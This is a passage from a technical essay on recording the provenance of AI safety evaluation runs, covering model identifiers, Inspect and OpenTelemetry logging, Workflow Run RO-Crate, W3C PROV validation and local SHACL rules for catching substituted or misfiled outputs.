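An attempt's record also has to identify the model, and a public name is the weakest way to do it. Providers can change what a name refers to, and people write the same name differently. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found results for one model under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and built a layer that maps such variants to one stable identifier. The list of the most frequently tested models in *Every Eval Ever* has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, though the names differ only in their hyphens. Merging names can combine results from different versions, because "gpt-4" may have pointed to another version on the day of the test, so a developer who merges them should also keep the original text.

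A dated snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, identifies a version that the provider has promised not to change. It is much better than an undated name, but the evaluator has to trust the provider to keep that promise, and not every provider includes a date. The naming guide in *Every Eval Ever* lists dated names for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models alongside an undated gemini-2.5-pro.

If the evaluator has the model's weights, a digest of the weight files is a stronger identifier. It should also cover any adapter and the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The same weights can still give different results on different systems, so a record also needs the hosting service or the serving program and its version. *Every Eval Ever* repeated a HELM reasoning test on the open model Pythia-6.9B, with matching prompts and settings that called for no randomness. The published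 run had empty answers and a score of zero, while the repeat had non-empty answers and earned some points. In the published run, the system serving the model had returned text beginning with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so every answer was cut to nothing. That run had apparently gone through the hosting company Together.ai, while the repeat used Hugging Face's software. In *Every Eval Ever*, 98% of results lack a known hosting service.

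For closed models, the evaluator can cite the provider's own identifiers. Inspect records an identifier for each request it sends to most major providers, including repeated requests, except in batch mode. It also records the provider's identifier for the response. If the developer later doubts that the new model wrote a harmful answer, it can ask the provider to look up that response. Whether the provider can do so depends on how long it keeps its logs, and an identifier alone doesn't show which weights produced the text. If two attempts have the same response identifier, at least one of them reused an output instead of getting a new one.

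One attempt can involve more than one model. Some services pass a request to a fallback model when the first model refuses, and routers choose a model for each request. If the fallback gives a harmful answer, the developer may count it against the model that refused. Inspect lists the fallbacks for each sample, but UK AISI notes that the list combines calls by the tested model, its subagents and the judge. A reader needs the requested and the actual model for every call to find out which model was replaced.

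### The identifier in *Every Eval Ever*

The *Every Eval Ever* schema recommends an identifier made of the evaluation's name, the model and the retrieval time, which is when someone created the record. The time of the evaluation itself goes in an optional field.

Suppose the developer runs its test twice on Monday, once with little randomness in the model's answers and once with more, and converts both logs on Friday. The two identifiers differ only in Friday's timestamps, so a reader can't tell from them which settings each run used. If the conversion script reads the clock once for the whole batch, the identifiers will be the same. Converting the first log again the following week produces a third identifier, and a reader may think there were three evaluations. In EvalEval's review, one contributor asked about runs of the same model with different settings, and another pointed out that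 the retrieval time changes if someone submits the same record twice. A third replied that the timestamp makes each identifier unique and that the project has no good readable way to express slightly different settings.

The scheme makes more sense for the project's main purpose, collecting published scores. Papers and leaderboards often omit the settings, so *Every Eval Ever* doesn't assume that any fixed set of parameters identifies a run. It gives each file a UUID, keeps conflicting results and leaves analysts to remove duplicates. The proposed way to correct a record is to add a new one and list each record's UUID in the other, so the original remains available. The UUID is therefore a safer key for joining data than the readable identifier, which works better as a label.

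Neither identifies an attempt, since both refer to the whole file. The optional companion file has rows for individual samples, each with a sample identifier and a digest of the prompt and reference label, so five attempts at one prompt share both values. The main fields of a row don't include an attempt number, although the converter for Inspect logs does preserve it. The schema also requires a separate row for each metric, so a developer who scored 2,000 attempts for both harm and accuracy would have 4,000 rows. Counting rows as attempts would double the sample size and understate the standard error by about 30%. A developer who uses this format for safety results should add each attempt's UUID to the row's optional metadata and count distinct UUIDs instead of rows.

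## Capturing each attempt with workflow lineage

Once each attempt has an identifier, the developer has to record what went into it, what ran and what came out. Scientific workflow systems record this lineage automatically.

### The plan and what actually ran

Workflow researchers call the plan of a computation *prospective provenance* and the account of what happened *retrospective provenance*. Leo and colleagues describe the plan as a machine-readable specification of the steps, with the data and software each step needs. In the running example, the plan must therefore name the model, its settings, the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts.

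An evaluation needs both, because a log without the plan doesn't reveal missing attempts, and the plan doesn't show which attempts timed out.

Workflow engines differ in when they produce the final provenance record. StreamFlow, which runs workflows across several computing sites, saves provenance to a database and converts it to a shareable format when a user asks. COMPSs, a programming system for supercomputers, works out the task graph only while the program runs, so no full plan exists beforehand. Its runtime records the data that the program uses and produces. Agent evaluations also lack a full plan, since the model decides during the attempt whether to search the web again or answer. Both StreamFlow and COMPSs record the information during the run, though they may convert it later.

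Reconstructing lineage after a run is much weaker than capturing it during the run. Someone has to infer from file names and dates which step produced each output in a folder, and copying a file can change its date. A script that creates one "attempt" entry for every output it finds will assign an origin even to an output that somebody pasted into the folder.

*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) goes beyond run-time capture by proposing that the execution system use lineage to decide what to replay and which results are out of date. If the developer corrected one prompt, such a system could mark that prompt's five outputs as stale and keep the other 1,995. This would prevent some of the stale-record errors described earlier, but the system would have to treat five planned repeats as separate steps rather than reuse one result for all of them.

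### The action in Workflow Run RO-Crate

An RO-Crate is a folder of research data with a metadata file at the top level that describes the contents and how they relate. Workflow Run RO-Crate extends the format to record software runs. Its three profiles, or sets of rules, are Process Run Crate, Workflow Run Crate and Provenance Run Crate, each of which builds on the one before.

All three describe an execution as an *action*. These are the main fields in Workflow Run RO-Crate's *Process Run Crate*:

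| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `@id` | Identifier of the execution | Required, preferably a random UUID |
| `instrument` | Software that ran | Required |
| `object` | Inputs | Optional |
| `result` | Outputs | Recommended |
| `agent` | Person or organisation that started it | Recommended |
| `endTime` | When it finished | Recommended |
| `actionStatus` | Completed or failed | Optional |

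For the fourth attempt at the drug question, the action could look like this:

```json
{
  "@id": "urn:uuid:7c1e9b52-3f0a-4d68-9a27-b4e5d1c60f83",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "name": "drug-dose, attempt 4",
  "instrument": {"@id": "#harness"},
  "object": [
    {"@id": "prompts/drug-dose.txt"},
    {"@id": "config/run.yaml"},
    {"@id": "#model-version"}
  ],
  "result": {"@id": "outputs/drug-dose-4.json"},
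  "agent": {"@id": "#evaluation-team"},
  "startTime": "2026-11-16T10:42:07Z",
  "endTime": "2026-11-16T10:43:31Z",
  "actionStatus": "CompletedActionStatus"
}
```

The profile has no field for a model, so the example lists the harness as the instrument and the model version as an input. The example omits the reference label because listing it under `object` would mean that the attempt used it, and a reader might conclude that the model had seen the answer. The label belongs in a second action, for the judge, with the label and `drug-dose-4.json` as inputs and the verdict as the result. That file is also the attempt's output, so it links the two actions.

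Some of the profile's rules are too loose for a safety evaluation. An action is valid even if it lists no inputs or no outputs. Under the profile, readers should assume an action succeeded if its status is missing, so an attempt that crashed before anyone wrote its status would count as complete. A developer should require `object`, `result` and `actionStatus` in its own records.

If all 2,000 outputs are in one log file and each action lists that file as its result, readers can't tell from the actions which output came from which attempt. The developer can save each output in its own file or enter its text as a value, which the profile also allows.

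### Which profile keeps attempts apart

The number of actions depends on the profile and on what the developer counts as one execution:

| Profile | One action stands for | Actions in the example | Attempts separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | The command that started the run | 1 | No |
| Process Run Crate | An attempt | 2,000 | Yes |
| Workflow Run Crate | The whole run | 1 | No |
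| Provenance Run Crate | The run, each attempt, and each model or tool call | About 24,000 | Yes |

Process Run Crate is therefore the least detailed profile that can separate attempts, as long as the developer writes one action for each. *Workflow Run Crate* adds a description of the plan and its parameters, but it treats the execution as a whole and leaves individual steps to the third profile. A developer who chose it would have a good description of the run but no record of which attempt produced which output.

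Workflow Run RO-Crate's *Provenance Run Crate* requires an action for every tool execution that the workflow starts. A step can be a workflow, so each attempt can contain its own model calls and tool calls. The profile links each execution to the planned step it carried out. It advises leaving out actions for steps that the engine skipped because a condition wasn't met. In an evaluation, an attempt could therefore be missing because it was deliberately skipped or because its record was lost, so the developer should record skips explicitly.

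Khan, Soiland-Reyes and colleagues presented CWLProv, the forerunner of these profiles, in 2019 for workflows in the Common Workflow Language. It used W3C PROV to describe every task, including intermediate data. This required a lot of support from the workflow engine, which Leo and colleagues suspect was one of the main reasons only cwltool, the language's reference engine, had adopted it when they wrote. They created three levels of detail partly so that other engines could start with an easy one.

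Workflow Run RO-Crate lists eight implementations, including Galaxy, Nextflow and StreamFlow. None is an AI evaluation framework, so a safety evaluator would have to write a converter. The format also works less well when one execution spans several sites, as an evaluation does if the model, the sandbox and the judge run in different places. Ellerm, Adams and colleagues (2025) extended Provenance Run Crate for distributed systems, where intermediate states may disappear before anyone can inspect them.

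### Adding prompts, responses and decisions

A generic action can hold a prompt but doesn't distinguish it from a settings file. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) added the missing types to W3C PROV. A model invocation uses a prompt and a model entry and generates a response. The model entry holds the model's name, provider and settings. A tool execution links to the invocations that informed it and to the agent that carried it out.

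Capturing an attempt takes two small changes to the code. The programmer marks each tool function with a decorator, a line that makes the software record the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. The programmer also wraps the model client to save each prompt and response.

Souza and colleagues designed the system around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of possible settings for the next one, and GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can spoil later layers. With the recorded graph, a researcher can start from a strange decision, find the prompt and response behind it, and follow its effects forward. In a safety test, the same kind of search could trace a harmful command at step 812 back to a web page the model read at step 790.

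The preliminary evaluation did not measure overhead. It consisted of five example queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, whose live sensor link was still under development. The method also depends on every model call going through the wrapper. If an agent program used another client for a side call, the graph would probably omit that call without showing a gap.

Measurements from other systems suggest that capture adds little time. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026), recording every agent decision, model exchange, code execution and supercomputer job added less than 1% to the runtime. Individual inferences there took around ten seconds, so a small recording delay was minor by comparison. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agents, reports a fixed overhead of 4.56 seconds plus 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds per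 intercepted call. At those rates, the 22,000 or so model and tool calls in the example would add 9 to 12 seconds. The fixed overhead matters more if the harness starts a new recorded process for each attempt, because 2,000 starts would add about two and a half hours of processing time. Starting the recorder once per run avoids nearly all of this.

### What the 2026 review finds missing

When a model chooses a workflow's path, Alnasir wants the record to include the model's version, the exact input, any preprocessing, the inference settings, the model's confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed, so that people can explain the choice. PROV-AGENT covers some of these details, but mainly for language models and similar systems, whereas a classifier may have no prompt or conversation to record.

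Suppose the developer's harness uses a small classifier to stop an attempt when its risk score exceeds 0.8. The harness stops one attempt at 0.81, before the model has produced anything harmful. A reader who sees only a short transcript and a harmless final message may count the attempt as safe. A record of the score, the threshold, the text the classifier read and the decision to stop would show that the harness ended the attempt early.

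Alnasir also warns that if parts of a workflow are restored from different moments, the program may run without an error but no longer continue the original process. In the resumed attempts described earlier, if the harness restores the conversation from step 400 and the sandbox from step 380, the model may refer to files that no longer exist, and the resulting mistakes will look like ordinary behaviour. The saved state needs one identifier that covers both the conversation and the sandbox.

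A container image packages the software environment of a step, but Alnasir notes that it doesn't identify the model weights, the random seed or the decisions made during the run.

### What evaluation and tracking tools capture

Inspect already records much of what lineage requires. For the plan, UK AISI lists fields for the task's version and arguments, the model settings, the software packages and the Git commit, which identifies a saved version of the code. A "dirty" flag shows whether the code had uncommitted changes but not what they were, so a developer should commit its code before any run it intends to publish. If someone changes a setting during a run, Inspect can record who did it, when and why.

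Inspect records the events within each attempt in a transcript. A model event contains the messages, available tools, settings and output, and shows whether the output came from a cache. The cache field would expose the repeated-output error described earlier. Tool events contain the arguments and the result. Events for sandbox commands are less complete because Inspect truncates their input and output to 100 lines. If a model writes a 400-line script, the developer may need to save the file separately.

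MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, can receive this information through an add-on. Sinha reports in *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow* that the add-on creates a parent run for each evaluation and a child run for each task. With tracing on, it turns each Inspect event into a span, a timed record of one operation. Scores appear beside the traces, so a reviewer can sort by score and open the conversation. But the add-on gets its data from Inspect's hooks, so it can't independently check them. An event that Inspect fails to report will be missing from both Inspect's records and MLflow's.

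OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, describes each run of a job and the datasets it read and wrote. That suits a nightly job that merges tables. In the example, a typical OpenLineage record would show that an evaluation job read a prompt file and wrote a log, but it would not show the 2,000 attempts inside the log. The developer could define each attempt as a separate job run, but would still need to store the text of prompts and outputs separately.

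OpenTelemetry is a standard for monitoring software in operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record each model call as a span. It has a field for the model requested, and it recommends recording the model that answered and the provider's response identifier. A mismatch between the two model names can reveal a fallback. But system instructions, input messages and output messages are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. A developer who kept the defaults could have 12,000 spans with token counts and finish reasons, but no text to show whether the answers were safe. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces, which is sensible for a busy website, but an evaluation needs a record of every attempt.

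OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an optional event that stores the text separately from the traces. An evaluator who uses it should put the attempt's UUID on both the event and the trace. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure software, describes the conventions as still in development, so they may change, and the record should include the version used.

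| Tool | Usual unit | Prompts and outputs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Attempt, with events inside | Kept by default | Most raw requests |
| MLflow add-on | Task run, with spans inside | Kept if tracing is on | Anything Inspect doesn't report |
| OpenLineage | Job run | Stored elsewhere | Attempts within a run |
| OpenTelemetry | Model call | Opt-in | Text and attempt identifier |

### Keeping the raw requests

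An Inspect model event records messages in Inspect's own format. Inspect translates them into the provider's format before sending them, and some of the errors described earlier arose in that translation. The raw request shows the translated messages. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The option `--log-model-api` keeps them for every call.

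The default works well for finding constant faults. If Inspect never passes on a reasoning setting, the first request will show it. The default works less well for intermittent faults. Suppose a random 1% of the 12,000 model calls go out with part of the system prompt missing and return no error, and Inspect keeps five raw requests. The chance that at least one of the five shows the fault is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. If the fault appears only after a long conversation, the first few calls will probably not show it.

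The objection to keeping everything is storage. Models generally don't remember earlier calls, so each request commonly repeats the whole conversation. If each turn adds $s$ kilobytes and an attempt takes $n$ calls, the requests add up to

$$s\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

At 4 kilobytes per turn, six calls take up 84 kilobytes per attempt and 168 megabytes for the run, which is trivial. With 500 calls, the records take up about 500 megabytes per attempt and one terabyte for the run, although the conversations themselves contain only 4 gigabytes of text.

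Most of that terabyte is repeated messages, which software can store once. Inspect has done this since version 0.3.206 and also uses stronger compression. UK AISI reports that logs are about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, with larger savings on longer tasks. Those figures are for whole logs, not raw requests alone, so a developer planning very long attempts should first measure storage in a small pilot. For a run the size of the example, there is little reason to discard any requests.

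Even a raw request doesn't reveal what the provider discarded before the text reached the model.

### What lineage demands of an evaluation

Taken together, these systems suggest five requirements for an evaluation log:

- Every output has exactly one producing action, with its own identifier.
- Every action lists its software version, model, settings and inputs.
- Every input is either the result of another recorded action or explicitly marked as coming from outside.
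- Failed, skipped and restarted attempts have entries too, and the plan shows how many attempts there should be.
- The harness writes the entries while it runs, separately from the list of outputs.

The last requirement makes the first one useful, because a script that derives the actions from the finished outputs will give every output a producer by construction.

### An error lineage catches: an output with no producing step

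Suppose five of the 2,000 attempts time out, and a clean-up script fills the empty outputs with last month's answers to the same prompts, which came from an older model. If 200 of the 1,995 real outputs are unsafe and all five old ones are safe, the published rate is 10.00% when it should be 10.03%, and nobody would notice the substitution from the rate.

The harness, however, recorded 1,995 completed actions with a result and five failed actions without one. The check looks for the action that lists each output as its `result`. It finds one action for each of 1,995 outputs and none for the other five. The five failed actions then show which attempts the script filled in.

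The check has to compare output identifiers and not text, because a pasted refusal may be identical to hundreds of genuine ones.

### An error lineage misses: a join in a spreadsheet

Suppose the harness exports a random sample of 200 outputs for human review, of which 20 are unsafe. The reviewers judge all 200 correctly. An analyst collects the verdicts in a spreadsheet beside the attempts' UUIDs, sorts the verdict column without sorting the rest, and saves the file, which the harness then imports.

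The spreadsheet still has 20 "unsafe" verdicts, now all at the bottom. If the outputs were in random order, only about two of the 20 harmful outputs are still marked unsafe. The other 18 or so are marked safe, and about 18 harmless outputs are marked unsafe.

The lineage looks fine. One action exported the outputs, another imported the verdicts, and both completed. The verdict file has no producing action, but the harness is designed to accept that because human judgments come from outside. Workflow Run RO-Crate explicitly allows intermediate actions to go unrecorded.

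The developer could add the missing action by hand, with the spreadsheet program as instrument, the analyst as agent, the outputs and reviews as inputs, and the joined file as result. An investigator would then know whom to ask but still couldn't see the error from the action, because it describes whole files and the mistake is in the order of the rows. Joining on the UUIDs wouldn't help, since each UUID is already next to the wrong verdict. Preventing the error requires the review tool to save each verdict with the attempt's UUID when the reviewer enters it, and the harness to import those entries directly.

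## Writing the history in W3C PROV and checking it

The spreadsheet error went unnoticed because the history described whole files and did not link each verdict to the output the reviewer had read. W3C PROV provides common terms that the harness, the judge and the review tool can use to record that link, and a published procedure for finding contradictions in the recorded history. A history can pass this procedure and still be wrong, so a developer also needs stricter rules of its own.

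### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the three core types in PROV's data model. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a prompt, label, output or verdict. An *activity*, such as an attempt, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so human reviewers and judge models are both agents.

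Because an entity has fixed aspects, the developer creates a new entity by rewording a prompt, and the new wording needs its own identifier. Two separate entities can have the same value, as two identical refusals do.

Five relations are enough for a simple record:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(a, e)` | Activity *a* began to use entity *e* |
| `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` | Activity *a* finished producing entity *e* |
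| `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` | Entity *e2* came from *e1*, or *e1* shaped it |
| `wasAssociatedWith(a, ag, pl)` | Agent *ag* had a role in activity *a*, following plan *pl* |
| `wasAttributedTo(e, ag)` | Agent *ag* bears some responsibility for entity *e* |

Derivation requires more than an activity using one thing and producing another. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a judge model might receive an output and return a verdict that does not depend on it. PROV has no test for derivation, so whoever writes the history has to assert it.

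### One attempt in twelve statements

The following statements describe the fourth attempt at the drug question and its automated verdict. They use PROV-N, a notation for human readers. The line numbers are not part of the notation, and the identifiers and digests are shortened. The prefix `prov:` marks PROV's terms and `ex:` marks the developer's.

```
1   activity(ex:attempt-7c1e, 2026-11-16T10:42:07Z, 2026-11-16T10:43:31Z,
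             [prov:type='ex:Attempt'])
2   used(ex:attempt-7c1e, ex:prompt-drug-dose, -)
3   wasAssociatedWith(ex:attempt-7c1e, ex:model, ex:run-plan)
4   entity(ex:output-7c1e, [prov:type='ex:Output', ex:sha256="9f2c"])
5   wasGeneratedBy(ex:output-7c1e, ex:attempt-7c1e, 2026-11-16T10:43:30Z)
6   activity(ex:judging-7c1e, 2026-11-16T11:05:10Z, 2026-11-16T11:05:14Z)
7   used(ex:judging-7c1e, ex:output-7c1e, -)
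8   used(ex:judging-7c1e, ex:label-drug-dose, -)
9   entity(ex:verdict-7c1e, [prov:type='ex:Verdict', prov:value="safe",
           ex:readSha256="9f2c"])
10  wasGeneratedBy(ex:verdict-7c1e, ex:judging-7c1e, 2026-11-16T11:05:14Z)
11  wasDerivedFrom(ex:verdict-7c1e, ex:output-7c1e)
12  wasAttributedTo(ex:verdict-7c1e, ex:judge)
```

Line 1 gives the attempt's identifier, start and end times, and type. Line 2 links the attempt to the prompt, with a hyphen where the harness recorded no time. In line 3, the model is the agent and the run's configuration is the plan. An agent can also be an entity, so the developer could add statements about where the model's weights came from. Line 4 records the output and its digest, and line 5 links the output to the attempt that produced it.

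As in the RO-Crate example, judging is a separate activity (line 6), with the output and the label as its inputs (lines 7 and 8). Line 9 holds the verdict and a second digest, which the judge's software computes from the text it received. Line 10 gives the time of the verdict, and line 11 links the verdict to this output. The label also influenced the verdict, but line 11 records only the output, so each verdict points to exactly one output. Line 12 names the judge.

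### How a validator checks the statements

*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) gives PROV's rules for a consistent history. It is a separate W3C Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard, and it calls a history valid if it passes two stages.

The validator begins by *normalising* the statements. It expands abbreviations, adds statements that others imply, and merges statements about the same thing, repeating these steps until nothing changes. It applies uniqueness constraints during the merging. If the harness recorded when the attempt started and a monitoring program recorded when it ended, the validator combines the two statements into one. If both programs recorded a start and the times differ by two seconds, the merge fails and the history is invalid.

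The validator then checks the order of events, the types of identifiers and a list of impossible patterns. These are five of the rules from section 6 of the Recommendation, without their time and attribute fields:

```
Constraint 24:  IF wasGeneratedBy(gen1; e, a) and wasGeneratedBy(gen2; e, a)
                THEN gen1 = gen2
Constraint 37:  IF wasGeneratedBy(gen; e, a1) and used(use; a2, e)
                THEN gen precedes use
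Constraint 39:  IF wasGeneratedBy(gen1; e, a1) and wasGeneratedBy(gen2; e, a2)
                THEN gen1 precedes gen2
Constraint 42:  IF wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)
                and wasGeneratedBy(gen1; e1, a1) and wasGeneratedBy(gen2; e2, a2)
                THEN gen1 strictly precedes gen2
Constraint 55:  IF 'entity' ∈ typeOf(id) and 'activity' ∈ typeOf(id)
                THEN INVALID
```

Here the event `gen` is the moment an activity finishes producing an entity, and the event `use` is the moment an activity begins to use one. "Precedes" means before or at the same moment, and "strictly precedes" means before.

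Constraint 55, a type check, makes a history invalid if an activity and an entity share an identifier. A harness could plausibly break this rule by filing each output under its attempt's UUID. Similarly, one of the impossibility rules forbids a usage and a generation from sharing an identifier. Both may end up as "event-1" if a program restarts its numbering for each kind of event.

To check the order, the validator draws an arrow from each event to every event that it must precede. The history is invalid if the arrows form a loop that includes a strict arrow. For example, if the judge's software reversed the two names in line 11 while the harness had them in the right order, the output would have to be both older and newer than the verdict. A history that contains only the reversed statement is valid, however, because PROV does not require the judging activity to read the output before it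 produces the verdict.

*An Online Validator for Provenance*, by Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides, lists the 20 ordering constraints that their software applies. Only Constraint 42 produces a strict arrow, and it applies only to derivations. A history with no `wasDerivedFrom` statements therefore can't fail the order check, so a developer who leaves out line 11 to save space also disables the check.

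### Why PROV allows two producers

An evaluator would like a guarantee that each output comes from a single event, and PROV nearly had such a rule. On 18 July 2012, Cheney (2012) proposed to the working group that each entity should have a unique generation, noting that nobody had argued against it, and closed the issue on 6 August after the review brought no further comment.

Three days later, Simon Miles objected in *ISSUE-473* that the draft rules made an example in PROV's own introductory guide invalid. In the example, an activity called "compile" consists of smaller steps, including "illustrate", and both activities can reasonably count as having generated the same chart. The editors suggested describing two charts, one more abstract than the other, but Miles replied that they would be the same chart with the same attributes, created at the same instant.

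Daniel's email of 10 August 2012, which quotes the discussion up to then, shows several members agreeing to a compromise about a day after the objection. Earlier in the discussion, Cheney had warned against simply dropping the rule that an event's identifier fixes all its details. Without that rule, a single event could have one worker finishing a widget on Monday, another on Tuesday and the factory on Friday. The compromise allowed one generation event for each pair of entity and activity, and required all events that generate the same entity to be simultaneous. These became Constraints 24 and 39.

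In the final text, two activities can therefore generate the same entity. They are supposed to do so at the same moment, but the validator does not compare the recorded times. In *Semantics of the PROV Data Model*, Cheney (2013) gives an example in which two activities generate one entity on dates exactly a year apart, and describes it as valid. Even the widget example is valid if the three statements use different event identifiers.

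PROV therefore accepts an evaluation record in which two attempts generated the same output. A harness with a caching fault could easily write such a record by listing the fifth attempt as a second producer of the fourth attempt's answer. The compromise also weakens the link between a verdict and its judge. A validator infers from line 12 that the judge took part in some activity that generated the verdict. The July rule would have required that activity to be the judging in line 6, but the final rule allows it to be another one, so the developer should add a `wasAssociatedWith` statement linking the judge to the activity in line 6.

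The group was probably right to change the rule. An output can have several producers at different levels of detail, such as the final model call, the attempt and the run. An evaluation needs a narrower rule, that exactly one attempt generated each output. PROV can't express this by itself because it has no "attempt" activity type.

### What a valid history can hide

Validators treat a missing statement as unknown, not as an error. If line 4 declares an output and line 5 is absent, a validator applies Inference 7 of the Recommendation and infers that an unidentified activity generated the output at an unidentified time. The five old answers that a clean-up script pasted into the log would therefore pass validation, although the lineage check caught them. A document containing only line 9 would also pass, even though it would record a verdict without the output being judged.

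**A verdict on the wrong output.** Suppose the judge read the fifth answer to the drug question and the software filed the verdict under the fourth. All twelve statements would still have the right types and a possible order. Validation compares the statements with each other, not with what the judge read. The second digest in line 9 would differ from the first, but validators don't compare them. Moreau and colleagues explain that a validator can ignore every added attribute except `prov:type`.

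**Contradictory timestamps.** If line 10 dated the verdict to 9:00, almost two hours before the output existed, the history would still be valid. Cheney and colleagues call recorded times "irrelevant" to the order of events, because a history may combine times from several computers whose clocks may disagree. Software may flag a suspicious time but does not have to. Times matter only where two statements describe the same event, as with the two start times, and then they must be equal. This is awkward for an evaluator, because a two-second difference between clocks can make a history invalid even though a verdict dated a month before the output can pass.

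**Contradictions between suppliers.** A PROV document can hold several *bundles*, named sets of statements, each with its own history. They suit an evaluation with several suppliers because a reader can see which supplier wrote each bundle. But validators check each bundle separately. If the harness maker's bundle has line 11 in the right order and the judge maker's bundle has it reversed, the document is still valid.

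The developer can merge the bundles before checking them. *Unification and flattening*, part of the documentation for the Python library prov, describes how to do this but warns that the Recommendation has no rule allowing it, since two bundles may use the same name for different things. If both suppliers use the name "attempt-4", merging could combine two unrelated attempts. Using UUIDs avoids this problem, provided the judge's software keeps the UUIDs that the harness assigned.

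Merging also makes validation slower. In the worst case, the running time of Moreau and colleagues' method grows with the cube of the number of statements. Checking one document for all 2,000 attempts could then take four million times as long as checking 2,000 separate documents, one for each attempt.

Cheney and colleagues recommend validation but don't require it. They say that software that produces PROV should make it valid, and that software that receives an invalid history may reject it. A supplier can therefore truthfully describe its export as PROV-compliant without running a validator, so a developer should ask for the validation report.

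### A local profile

The developer can close most of these gaps with a local profile, a set of extra rules for its own evaluations:

| Local rule | What PROV accepts without it |
|---|---|
| Exactly one attempt generated each output | An output with no known producer, or with two attempts |
| Each attempt used exactly one prompt | An answer to an unknown question |
| Each verdict derives from exactly one output | A verdict on nothing |
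| The judge's digest matches the output's | A verdict filed under another output |
| No attempt used a reference label | A model that saw the expected answer |
| The output's time is earlier than its verdict's | An old verdict on a new output |
| The number of attempts matches the plan | Attempts missing from the log |

Software can check such rules if the developer writes them in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* describes SHACL as a language for the structure of RDF graphs. RDF stores data as three-part statements, such as "output, was generated by, attempt", and W3C has published a translation of PROV into RDF. SHACL has been a Recommendation since July 2017, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core. Version 1.2 was still a draft when W3C (2026) updated it in March, so the two rules below use only features of the 2017 version.

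```turtle
ex:OutputRule a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Output ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path prov:wasGeneratedBy ;
    sh:qualifiedValueShape [ sh:class ex:Attempt ] ;
    sh:qualifiedMinCount 1 ;
    sh:qualifiedMaxCount 1
  ] .
```

ex:VerdictRule a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Verdict ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path prov:wasDerivedFrom ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxCount 1
  ] ;
  sh:property [
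    sh:path ( prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:sha256 ) ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:equals ex:readSha256
  ] .
```

`OutputRule` counts the attempts that generated each entity of type output, and the count must be exactly one. Other kinds of activity don't affect the count, so the history can also name the final model call as a producer. The rule would report each of the five pasted answers and any output recorded as generated by two attempts. It has to cover the whole run, because checking one attempt at a time would miss an output that two attempts share.

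`VerdictRule` requires each verdict to derive from exactly one thing. It then follows that link to the output and compares the output's digest with the one stored with the verdict. Without the second `sh:minCount`, a verdict and an output that both lacked a digest would pass this check.

The comparison works only if the judge's software computes its digest from the text it received, because a digest copied from the record will always match. The comparison also misses swaps between identical outputs. Such a swap does no harm if both outputs answer the same prompt, but the same refusal can be right for a request to injure someone and wrong for the drug question. Computing both digests from the prompt and output together solves this.

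The digest would have caught the spreadsheet error only if the review tool had exported the verdict and digest as a single value, such as "unsafe 9f2c", so that sorting could not separate them. Digests in a separate column would have stayed in place when the analyst sorted the verdicts, and each would still have matched the output beside it.

SHACL checks only what is in the data. An empty log satisfies both rules because it contains no outputs or verdicts to test, so the developer also needs the rule about the number of attempts, either with 2,000 written into it or with the number taken from the plan. Taking it from the plan requires counting attempts and comparing the total with another value, which goes beyond the core language. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 SPARQL Extensions* (2026) covers such rules, which use the query language SPARQL. SHACL reports can distinguish warnings from failures. A warning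 is more suitable for timestamps, since a fast judge on a computer with a slow clock may appear to answer before the model does.

No rule in the profile can tell whether the judge was right.

### Whether PROV is worth using

The main argument for PROV is that tools from different suppliers can share its terms. Three tools need three translators whether each pair has its own or each tool translates to PROV, but with more tools, PROV requires fewer. Six tools need 15 translators for separate pairs and only six with PROV. Extensions such as PROV-AGENT can represent model calls without changing PROV's basic relations.

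Moreau and colleagues assembled 168 test cases for PROV validators, of which 101 should pass and 67 should fail, and the working group adopted them as the way to establish that a validator complies with the standard. An outside evaluator can therefore use a different validator from the developer's and expect the same result. The test cases don't cover the local profile, which the developer has to publish along with the records.

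PROV is wordy. Twelve statements per attempt make 24,000 for the run, not counting those about individual model and tool calls. Storage is a minor concern, since with full identifiers and digests the statements would take up about 3 megabytes, compared with 168 megabytes for the raw requests. Readability is a bigger concern, because people will struggle to read so many statements. But the harness can generate them from its log, and reviewers can read the log instead.

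Adoption is a more serious problem. The evaluation tools described so far use their own record formats, so the developer would have to write and maintain an exporter. Validators are also scarce. When Moreau and colleagues wrote, they knew of two other public ones, and neither came in a readily installable release. A developer with one harness and one judge can get most of the benefit by applying the local rules directly to its own database, where a uniqueness constraint on the output's identifier has much the same effect as `OutputRule`. PROV becomes worth the effort when records have to combine several suppliers' work or go to an outsider who uses different tools.

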